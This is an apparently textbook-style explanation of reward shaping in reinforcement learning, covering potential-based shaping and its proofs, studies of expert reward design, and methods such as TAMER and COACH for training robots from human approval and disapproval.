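Equal rewards and punishments fail more badly if they ignore the size of a move. Suppose a program trains a robot to approach a light by giving it 1 whenever the light gets brighter and −1 whenever it gets dimmer. The robot can move forward in five small steps, back away in one large one, and gain 4 on every round trip, before discounting.

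### Rewards that cancel

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of shaping reward that rules out such profits. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, a program adds this shaping reward to the task reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

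Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short version of the proof. Suppose the robot passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on up to $s_T$. With each shaping reward discounted according to when it arrives, the total is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})].$$

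The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two cancel. The same happens for every state between the first and the last, which leaves

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as the path gets longer. The shaping rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the robot does. The robot doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the robot's movements are partly random, the sum still holds on every possible path, and therefore on average.

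The same argument covers near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best total under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short of the best total on the real task. Robots seldom reach the exact optimum, so this result is at least as useful as the theorem.

In the three-place task, let the potential be 1 at B and 0 at A and the goal.

| | Bonus for progress | Potential of 1 at B |
|---|---|---|
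| A to B | 1 | $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$ |
| B to A | 0 | $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$ |
| B to goal | 4 | $4 + 0.9 \times 0 - 1 = 3$ |
| Circling forever from A | 5.26 | $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 + \dots = 0$ |
| Driving to the goal from A | 4.6 | $0.9 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.6$ |

Circling is now worth 0 and reaching the goal is worth 3.6, the same as without shaping. The robot still gets an immediate reward of 0.9 for its first move in the right direction, so shaping continues to guide it toward the goal.

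The name "potential" comes from physics, where the potential energy an object gains depends only on where it starts and ends, not on the route. Jenner and colleagues develop this analogy into a way to check a shaping reward. If the reward comes from a potential, any two two-step routes with the same start and end states must have the same discounted total of shaping rewards. If the robot could also wait at A, two steps of waiting would earn no bonus for progress, while driving to B and back earns 1, so that bonus can't come from a potential.

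### What the theorem assumes

The potential of a final state needs care because the path ends there, before the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ can shrink to zero. Suppose that driving from B into a ditch next to the goal ends the attempt with no task reward. The designer has set the goal's potential to 0 but given the ditch a potential of 5 because it is so near the goal. Driving into the ditch then earns $0.9^2 \times 5 = 4.05$, more than the 3.6 for reaching the goal.

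The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to 0. Alternatively, the designer can treat a final state as one that the robot stays in forever. The robot then receives $(\gamma-1)\Phi(s_T)$ at every step, and the discounted sum of these rewards exactly cancels the leftover term.

The robot must also learn with the same discount factor that the shaping formula uses. Klassen lists three further conditions for learning without discounting: every policy must reach a final state with probability 1, no reward can follow that state, and its potential must be 0. Knox says in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner can store a separate value for each state. A robot with a neural network may not be able to represent the shifted values accurately, so it can end up with a different policy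 even though the best policy hasn't changed.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential form is necessary, meaning that any other shaping reward changes the best policy in some world with some task reward. So for a designer who knows nothing about how the world responds to the robot's actions, only the potential form is safe in every case. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. In the three-place task, for example, a progress bonus of 0.8 is not derived from a potential, yet the robot still drives to the goal.

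Designers can rule out some transitions in advance. They know, for instance, that a robot can't jump from one side of a room to the other. Jenner and colleagues showed that even with this kind of knowledge, the potential form is still the only safe form of bonus, as long as the robot might be able to choose between any two states that can follow the current one. To be sure that another bonus is harmless, a designer needs more specific knowledge of the dynamics or the task reward.

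### The same best policy, but perhaps no faster

The theorem applies only to policies after learning is complete. It doesn't cover how long learning takes, and a potential that favours the wrong states can slow learning down.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that giving a Q-learning robot shaping rewards from a potential $\Phi$ has the same effect on learning as adding $\Phi(s)$ to every starting entry for state $s$ in its table. If one robot receives the shaping rewards, another receives only the changed table, and both have the same experiences, they make identical updates.

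The three-place task illustrates this, with a potential of 1 at B and a learning rate of 0.5. The first robot's table starts at 0. When it moves from A to B, the shaping reward of 0.9 raises the entry for that move to 0.45. The second robot gets no reward for the move, but its entries at B start at 1, so the discounted value of the next state is 0.9 and the entry also rises to 0.45. If both robots then move back to A, their entries for that move each fall by half of 0.595. The second robot's entries stay $\Phi(s)$ higher than the first's. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest entry, and the usual rules for choosing actions give both robots the same behaviour.

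For a table-based learner, a potential acts as a first guess at the values. This helps explain the theorem, because Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting table. But if the first guess for a dead end is 10, the robot will keep going back there until experience lowers that value. Guesses that are too low can be worse. Wiewiora points out that a robot whose values start below the correct ones may need exponential time to find the goal even once. In a deterministic world, values that start too high reduce this to polynomial time, because the robot favours actions it hasn't tried.

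The best potential for a state would be its true optimal value. In the three-place task, that is 3.6 at A and 4 at B. The shaped reward is then 0 for each correct move and −0.76 for turning back at B, so the robot would only have to look one step ahead. Even a rough estimate of these values can help.

Ng, Harada and Russell tried such estimates in a grid where 80 per cent of moves went as intended and each step earned a reward of −1. The robot could cover about 0.8 squares per step on average, so they estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In another version, the robot had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag it collected raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps in a direct journey to the goal. Rewards for subgoals can therefore be potential-based, provided the robot's state records which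 flags it has collected.

Even a perfect potential can fail to speed up learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this on a simulated 25-by-25 grid, with the true optimal values as the potential. Whether the robot benefits depends on the initial values in its table. If they are 0, a correct move earns 0 and its entry stays at 0, so the robot can't distinguish it from a move it hasn't tried. The experiments fix this by starting every entry slightly below 0, so that the entry for a correct move rises above the others the first time the robot makes that move.

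In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) found a further drawback of potential-based rewards, using simulated robot arms. A robot had to push a box across a table to a target, and one step in ten was a random movement. A program turned a rough plan of the route into shaping rewards. No learner came to reach the target consistently with potential-based rewards or without shaping. With a looser kind of shaping based on the same plan, some succeeded consistently after about 300 attempts.

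They blame the cancellation that makes potentials safe. If an untrained robot wanders to a useful place and then away again, it gains a reward and then loses it. The detour adds nothing to the total reward counted from the start of the attempt, so the robot learns nothing from it about which way to go.

Their looser method gives the robot a reward of 1 at every step it spends in the target region, and at most some smaller amount $\Delta$ at every step elsewhere. Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.5 and the robot can be at the target from the tenth step on. It could receive 0.5 at every step forever, or nothing for nine steps and then 1 at every step after that. The target is the better choice if $\gamma^9$ is greater than 0.5, which means a discount factor above about 0.93. A high discount factor made the loop between A and B more attractive, but here it favours the target, because the robot keeps receiving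 the larger reward after it arrives. The method guarantees that the robot will end up in the right place, but not that it will take the best route, which may be acceptable for a task like pushing a box.

### How much practice can a good hint save?

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that a hint can reduce how much practice a learner needs, but they use the hint differently. They start with an algorithm that explores systematically by adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The designer supplies a rough value $\tilde V(s)$ for each state and a factor $\beta$ such that the true optimal value is never more than $\beta\tilde V(s)$. The algorithm uses this upper bound to scale down its exploration bonuses and cap its own estimates.

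The cap lets the robot rule out parts of the world. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 8, and the corridor on the left leads to a state with a rough value of 3. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the corridor can be worth at most 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, so after a few visits the robot stops going there and never has to explore the places it can reach only through the corridor. If $\beta$ is 3, the cap is 3 × 3 = 9, which is more than 8, so the robot has to explore the corridor.

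Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total reward the robot misses by not following the best policy from the start. The main term in their bound on regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of attempts and the number of states that the hint can't rule out. Halving the remaining states therefore roughly halves the attempts needed to reduce the average regret per attempt to a given level. The rest of the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of attempts.

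In simulated mazes, the hint helped most when the robot started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the robot could ignore the other half. It helped less when the robot started at one end and had to travel the whole corridor with or without the hint. Hints with a $\beta$ of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning, especially in mazes with few routes to the goal.

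This result is the best theoretical support for the idea that shaping reduces the practice a learner needs, but it applies only to small environments with discrete states and to a learner that builds a model of them. The researchers also made their hints by distorting the correct values, which the designer of a real robot doesn't know. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) contrasts this result with work on simpler learners that explore by making occasional random moves. For those learners, potential-based shaping has no direct effect on efficiency, which depends instead on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential.

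### Turning advice into potentials

People usually find it easier to give advice about actions than to put a number on every state. "Go right or down" is natural advice for a robot whose goal is in the bottom right-hand corner, but it is awkward to express as a potential. If a designer gives "go right" a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, the difference between them is 0 before discounting, so the robot gets no extra reward for following the advice.

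In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed that the robot learn a suitable potential while it learns the task. The designer writes the advice as an ordinary reward $R^\dagger$, and the robot learns a second table $\Phi(s,a)$ from the negative of that reward. Once this table is accurate, it satisfies, on average,

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a'),$$

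where $a'$ is the robot's next action. Rearranged, this gives $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = R^\dagger(s,a)$. The shaping reward has the form of a potential difference and yet equals the advice.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid, with a program that rewarded every attempt to move right or down. When they added this reward directly, the robot found a loop and got worse with practice, as happened with the bicycle. When they used the learned potential instead, the robot learned much faster with the same advice than with none. The method also did best of the five methods compared on a pole-balancing task. They concluded that it left the best policy unchanged as long as the second table started at 0.

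*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this conclusion was wrong. Shaping shifts the robot's values by the current potential, not the initial one. When the potential depends only on the state, the shift is the same for every action and does no harm. Here the shift differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best.

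If the shaping reward does come to equal the advice, the robot is learning to maximise the task reward plus the advice, which is the same sum that produced the loop.

Behboudian and colleagues showed the flaw on a four-square grid, using advice that led away from the goal. The robot never settled on the best policy, even with much more exploration. They corrected the method by adding the current potential back whenever the robot chose an action. The robot now overcame bad advice, but good advice slowed it down. Learning the advice made the potential more negative, so the correction discouraged the moves that the advice favoured.

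Their replacement keeps the advice out of the reward. The robot learns its task values from the task reward alone, learns the value of the advice in a separate table, and adds the two only when choosing an action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. In their tests, this sped up learning when the advice was good and let the robot recover when it was bad. But the designer has to decide how quickly the advice fades. On the four-square grid, the researchers faded the bad advice over 5 attempts and the good advice over 50, choosing the settings that worked best. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the setting this way without running the tests.

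Fading is common in robot training. *Dex4D* faded the reward for staying near the object so that the final stage wouldn't train the hand to hover. When the reward fades, a robot still needs to explore enough to unlearn a bad habit. The behaviour of the rats that kept rearing while they pressed a lever suggests that early habits can outlast their rewards.

### When experts write the rewards

Most designers write a reward, train the robot, watch what it does and then change the reward, without using potentials or fading. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn that although good shaping can make learning much faster, naive rewards can conflict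 with the intended behaviour and lead to erratic performance.

In 2023, Booth and colleagues published a test of how well this works in a very simple world. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Thirty experts each chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

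For 53 per cent of the experts, the best policy under their reward was not the best policy for the task. Many had judged how good each situation was by itself, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up over time. Suppose an expert chooses plausible rewards of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. If a typical round trip takes 6 hungry steps from the water to the food, 6 steps of eating, and 6 steps back both hungry and thirsty, the creature earns $3 + 6 - 6 = 3$. If it stays at the water for those 18 steps and is thirsty on a tenth of them, it earns about 6. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water and drink, which scores 0 on the task.

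The study also found that 68 per cent of the experts had overfitted their reward, meaning that it worked well with the algorithm and settings they used but worse with others. In separate experiments, the researchers compared thousands of rewards under different learning rates, discount factors and algorithms. A reward's rank under one set-up was a poor guide to its rank under another. A robot team that changes its algorithm may therefore have to redesign a reward that used to work. Using a potential wouldn't fully prevent this, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that a particular algorithm will find it as quickly.

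The experts had limited time and an unfamiliar task, so a team that works on one robot for months might do better, but published rewards for self-driving cars suggest that experience isn't enough. Knox describes a 2023 review, written with colleagues, that compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards they could check gave the crash a higher total. For example, a car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing ends with 3, while the parked car has 0.

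Shaping was part of the problem. Of the eight papers with shaping that the team examined in full, only two acknowledged using it. None separated the shaping reward from the task reward, and none used a method known to be safe. Knox recommends writing a correct task reward first, adding any shaping separately, and tracking both totals during training. In the bicycle example, this would have shown the shaped total climbing while the task total stayed flat.

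Comparing drives requires no training, and it works equally well on a reward written by a language model. The comparison has to cover risk as well as the order of outcomes. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. These rewards put the outcomes in the right order, but the car still earns more on average by driving than by staying parked if it crashes on fewer than one drive in six. The crash penalty would have to be about 100,000 to make driving worthwhile only when the car crashes on fewer than one drive in 10,000. Some training programs clip very large rewards, which would undo this correction without warning.

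## How should a robot interpret a person's approval and disapproval?

A person can train a robot live with one button for "good" and another for "bad", without writing a reward formula, but the robot's designer still has to decide what a press means. Suppose a robot on its way to a charger turns left at a doorway, and the person presses "good". The press could be a reward of 1, in which case the robot should try to collect as much reward as it can over time. It could mean that left is the right way to turn at this doorway. Or it could mean that turning left was better than what the robot usually does there.

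The choice matters most once the robot always turns left and the person, now satisfied, stops pressing. If presses are rewards, turning left no longer brings any, and the robot may start trying other actions. If they are verdicts, silence carries no information, so the robot keeps turning left. If they are comparisons, silence means the robot did about as well as usual, so it also has no reason to change.

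### Approval as reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) started with the simplest option, which was to add the trainer's rewards to those from the environment. People trained a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen, and the robot used Q-learning to maximise the discounted sum of both, with a discount factor of 0.75.

The trainers used the reward signal both to comment on what the robot had done and to steer what it would do next. If a person gives a reward to encourage the robot to pick up a bowl, Q-learning credits the reward to whatever the robot did last, which may have been putting down a spoon. Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot to take guidance as well, and in a second study it learned significantly better on several measures. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also report, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, that people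 changed how they trained as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

People also tend to give more reward than punishment, even when the learner performs badly. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, note that 16 of the 18 kitchen trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the robot was generally at its worst. In two of their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of those trainers had taught programs that couldn't clear even ten lines in a game of Tetris.

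### Why praise can keep a robot from finishing

This generosity causes trouble for a robot that looks far ahead. A person's praise can lead it into a loop, just as a badly designed bonus made the simulated bicycle rider circle. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit, a route the robot can repeat forever, earning more praise than blame on each lap. Reaching the goal ends the attempt and the praise, so a robot that maximises praise has a reason to avoid the goal.

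With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. If the goal is 19 steps away and each step toward it also earns 0.5, those steps are worth only about 8.7 in total. The person would have to add a reward of about 50 on arrival to make finishing worth as much as looping. If each press counts as 1, few people would think of pressing the button 50 times.

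Knox and Stone tested this with a simulated robot in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Online workers each trained a robot with one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1. A program learned to predict the trainer's rewards and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move. This made the robot nearly optimal at collecting the predicted reward, so the researchers could attribute failures to the goal of accumulating praise rather than to slow learning.

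The robots did worse as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 trainers, 35 created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who gave more punishment than reward. Some trainers adapted. With a discount factor of 0.99 or 1, most gave mainly punishment, and one person in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Each group had only 7 to 10 trainers, but a second analysis found the same pattern using reward models from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, even though the car collected more predicted praise than with a discount factor of 0.

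A designer can avoid the problem by using a low discount factor, so that the robot gives little weight to future reward. Earlier systems that learned from human reward had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, which are low for reinforcement learning, though nobody had remarked on the pattern. A designer can also remove the end of the task. In a repeat of the grid experiment, with 20 to 23 trainers per group, the robot went straight back to the start when it reached the goal, so praise could continue and counted as a consequence of getting there. All the discount factors below 1 then worked about equally well.

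The far-sighted robots also learned more than a route. Knox and Stone took the 19 robots that had trained successfully with a discount factor of 0.99 and started each one from ten different squares off the best path. Eighteen reached the goal from every square. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 in the 0.9 group and none with lower discount factors. A robot that adds up approval can therefore learn what the trainer wants it to achieve, and might find a better route than the trainer had in mind.

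That result depends on a world small enough for the program to keep recalculating every square. When the program concentrated on squares near the robot, as it would have to in a large task, the robot took an average of 272 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93. Knox and Stone suspect praise was again responsible. All values start at 0, and praise raises the values of places the robot already knows, so unexplored places look worse and the robot stays where it is, a problem that removing the end of the task doesn't solve.

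### TAMER: a verdict on the last action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) had already described TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a system that doesn't add up approval. Knox and Stone argue that a person watching the robot has thought ahead to the consequences of its actions. Someone who sees a robot drive away from its charger can press "bad" immediately, without waiting for the battery to run out. Each signal can therefore serve as a label for a recent action, and the robot only has to predict which action the person would like best. This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.

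TAMER describes each combination of state $s$ and action $a$ by a list of numbers, its features $f(s,a)$. In its simplest form, it predicts the person's signal by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, written $w \cdot f(s,a)$. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It collects any signal $h$ that the person has given since the last step. If there is none, it leaves the weights alone, because the person may have looked away or may be satisfied.
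2. If there is a signal, it compares $h$ with the prediction for the last action and corrects the weights: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[h - w\cdot f]\,f$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
3. It predicts the signal for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

With a single feature equal to 1, a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting prediction of 0, the first "good" raises the prediction to 0.2 and the second raises it to 0.36. Each "bad" lowers the prediction for that action, and once another action has a higher prediction, the robot tries that one instead. A good trainer therefore directs the robot's exploration, and Knox and Stone found that their learners needed no random moves.

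This version works if the robot acts about once every few seconds. When it acts several times a second, it takes another action before the person can react to the last one. In that case, TAMER divides each signal among recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the person was responding to each. Suppose the robot acts every 0.15 seconds, and the designer assumes that reactions take 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely.

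| When the action took place | Overlap with the reaction window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | None | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

The program multiplies the features of each action by its share $c_t$, adds the results to get $\bar f = \sum_t c_t f_t$, and uses $\bar f$ in place of $f$ when it corrects the weights. Neighbouring actions that the person didn't mean to reward also get some of the credit, but they vary from one press to the next, so over many presses the intended action should gain the most.

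Knox and Stone tried the simple version on Tetris. The program chose where to place each falling piece, and made these choices less than once a second. Nine people trained it with two keys on a keyboard. Each practised for two runs, and the results come from the third.

| Learner | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER with a human trainer | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
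| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned fastest by a wide margin, but the best of the other methods eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. In *TAMER*, their first account of the system, Knox and Stone (2008) report that most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the program could improve. Knox and Stone suspect that the way the program updated its simple model limited how much it could improve. Four of the nine trainers had no background in computer science.

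Knox and Stone tested the version of TAMER with divided credit on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. Nineteen people each trained three cars for 20 attempts per car, with the first car as practice. The comparison was Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that learned from the task reward. On average, TAMER did better than a Sarsa learner tuned for the first three attempts. It also beat one tuned for all 20 attempts during the first five, after which the two were about level. Cars trained by the best five trainers beat both Sarsa learners, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 attempts.

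### From features to camera images

TAMER's simple model needs a person to choose useful features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network that took two successive screen images from the Atari game *Bowling* as input. These images contain 51,200 numbers, too many to learn from in a few minutes of feedback. So before anyone gave feedback, the team trained part of the network to compress the images into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. The program stored every feedback signal and reused it many times, because people pressed a key only about once every 25 time steps.

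Nine people each trained the program for 15 minutes, after playing two games and practising as trainers for 10 minutes. The program passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes. By the end it had also passed an expert player's score, and six of the nine people had trained a program that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. Standard deep reinforcement learning methods also failed in 15 minutes, and earlier ones had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

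The experiment supports the claim that people can judge a task better than they can perform it, but it complicates the idea that they judge each action as they see it. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell before pressing a key, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues had to spread credit over the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds, and a distribution that favoured the most recent second did worse. The trainers were responding partly to the outcome, which came soon enough to fit within that window. If a robot's mistake shows only a minute later, a person who waits for the result will praise or blame the wrong actions.

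### The same action can earn praise and then blame

TAMER predicts how much a person likes an action, regardless of how well the robot has been doing. Skinner's dog trainer, by contrast, rewards a turn toward the cupboard at first and ignores it later. Knox and Stone expected people's standards to rise in this way, so TAMER gives recent signals more weight. But this only helps it adjust after the standard has changed.

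MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner behaved earlier. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing some green ones. The dogs followed a script. In the first two attempts, some walked straight through the green squares, some took a detour around them, and some took the best route. Every dog then took the detour, and the researchers recorded each person's response to its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

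People gave that step an average of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −10.8 if it had been good, and −18.3 if it had always taken the detour. The action was identical in every case, so the difference came from the dog's earlier behaviour.

In 2015, Mark Ho and colleagues asked whether people use rewards and punishments to reinforce behaviour or to communicate. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, Ho's group found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, and that their feedback often lets a learner that adds it up gain more by repeating a loop of actions. Both findings make more sense if people are communicating. Someone who says "good" when a dog returns to the path means that returning was right, and doesn't expect the dog to leave the path again to get another "good". A trainer who meant each signal as a reward to be added up would try to avoid such loops.

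### COACH: a comparison with present habits

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for feedback of this kind, called COACH, or "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It treats a person's signal as an estimate of the action's advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ under its current policy. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward if the robot takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows that policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over all actions, weighted by $\pi(s,a)$. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than the robot's usual behaviour and negative when it is worse.

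Suppose a robot can take a slow, medium or fast route to its charger, worth 1, 2 and 3. If it nearly always takes the slow route, $V$ is about 1, so the medium route has an advantage of 1 and the fast route an advantage of 2. Once it nearly always takes the fast route, $V$ is about 3, so the medium route's advantage falls to −1 and the fast route's to 0. A trainer who followed these numbers would praise the medium route at first and criticise it later, give more praise for bigger improvements, and stop praising the fast route once it had become a habit. Animal trainers use all three strategies.

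The dog experiment only partly fits this account. Dogs that had always taken the detour and dogs that had previously taken the best route both received negative marks for taking the detour, with no significant difference between the groups. If people's signals matched the advantage, the first group should have received about 0 and the second group the lowest marks. People evidently compare behaviour with what the learner did before, but some also seem to punish the learner for failing to improve.

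COACH stores the policy as a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$. When the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the person gives feedback $f$, the program changes those numbers by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise moves $\theta$ in that direction, blame moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ keeps common actions from having too much influence just because the robot takes them more often. Suppose the robot has two actions and stores a preference score for each, and each action's probability depends on the difference between the scores. With a learning rate of 0.1, one "good" raises the praised action's score by 0.05 if its probability is 0.5, but by only 0.01 if its probability is 0.9.

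The update works because of an earlier result by Sutton and colleagues. To increase the total reward a robot can expect, a program should change $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a),$$

where $\mu(s)$ reflects how often the robot visits each state. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so if some rise, others fall by the same total amount, and the gradients add up to 0. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ from every $Q^\pi(s,a)$ in a state therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and what remains is the advantage. If the person's signal equals the advantage on average, COACH moves in the right direction on average and reaches at least a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

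In ordinary actor-critic learning, a program called the critic uses rewards to estimate the advantage, which is how much better or worse each step went than expected. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes COACH as replacing the critic with a person. But a person can't calculate an advantage and has to guess the robot's policy by watching it, so COACH's proof of convergence applies to an idealised trainer.

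### Two minutes with a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or stay still. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller that gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1. COACH applied each signal to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and with decreasing weight to the actions before that. For signals of +1 and −1, the weight halved about every 0.45 seconds going back in time. For +4, an action from two minutes earlier still had about 70 per cent of the full weight, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a whole sequence.

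The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time spent checking it:

- It followed a pink ball.
- It approached the ball when far away and backed off when near.
- It hid from the ball by backing away when near and turning away when far.
- It went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught the response to each object separately, and the robot combined them when both were present.
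- It drove to the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and gave +4 when it arrived. Afterwards it went there without the ball.

With TAMER, the robot learned the first three behaviours but failed at the last two, and it tended to forget what it had already learned. In a test designed to show why, the trainer pressed "good" many times in quick succession when the robot stayed still on seeing the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer pressed "good" once, it drove forward.

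For example, suppose the quick presses had led TAMER to predict a signal of 5 for staying still and 4.5 for driving forward. If the trainer then praises staying still with a single press, the signal is only 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction for staying still falls to $5 + 0.2 \times (1-5) = 4.2$, so driving forward now has the higher prediction. COACH avoids this because any positive signal makes the praised action more likely.

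These trials show that COACH can work on real hardware with noisy images, but the trainer had helped design the algorithm and knew which strategies suited it. The team had also written the image features by hand. A later version, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), learned directly from images in the game Minecraft.

A trainer may not give the kind of feedback that COACH assumes. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses feedback given as rewards, judgements about the right policy, or advantages. It shows that COACH can settle on poor behaviour with any of the three, even advantages. It also proposes a variant, E-COACH, and proves that it converges for all three. This is useful because the dog and kitchen experiments suggest that people don't keep to one kind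 of feedback.

### Combining approval with a task reward

If a robot receives both a person's feedback and a task reward, its designer can use the feedback to get it started, because feedback arrives quickly. The feedback contains mistakes, so the designer can use the task reward, which is reliable but often late, to correct what the robot has learned.

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) compared eight ways to combine a person's feedback with the task reward on Mountain Car. A person first trained a TAMER model, which predicts approval $\hat H(s,a)$ for each action. A Sarsa learner then practised for 500 attempts, using both the task reward and the model's predictions. Four methods did well enough to be compared again in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), which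 added a pole-balancing task.

| Method | How the robot uses predicted approval |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds $\beta\hat H(s,a)$ to the task reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds $\beta\hat H(s,a)$ to the action's value, both when learning and when choosing |
| Action biasing | Adds $\beta\hat H(s,a)$ to the action's value only when choosing |
| Control sharing | With probability $\beta$, takes the action with the highest predicted approval |

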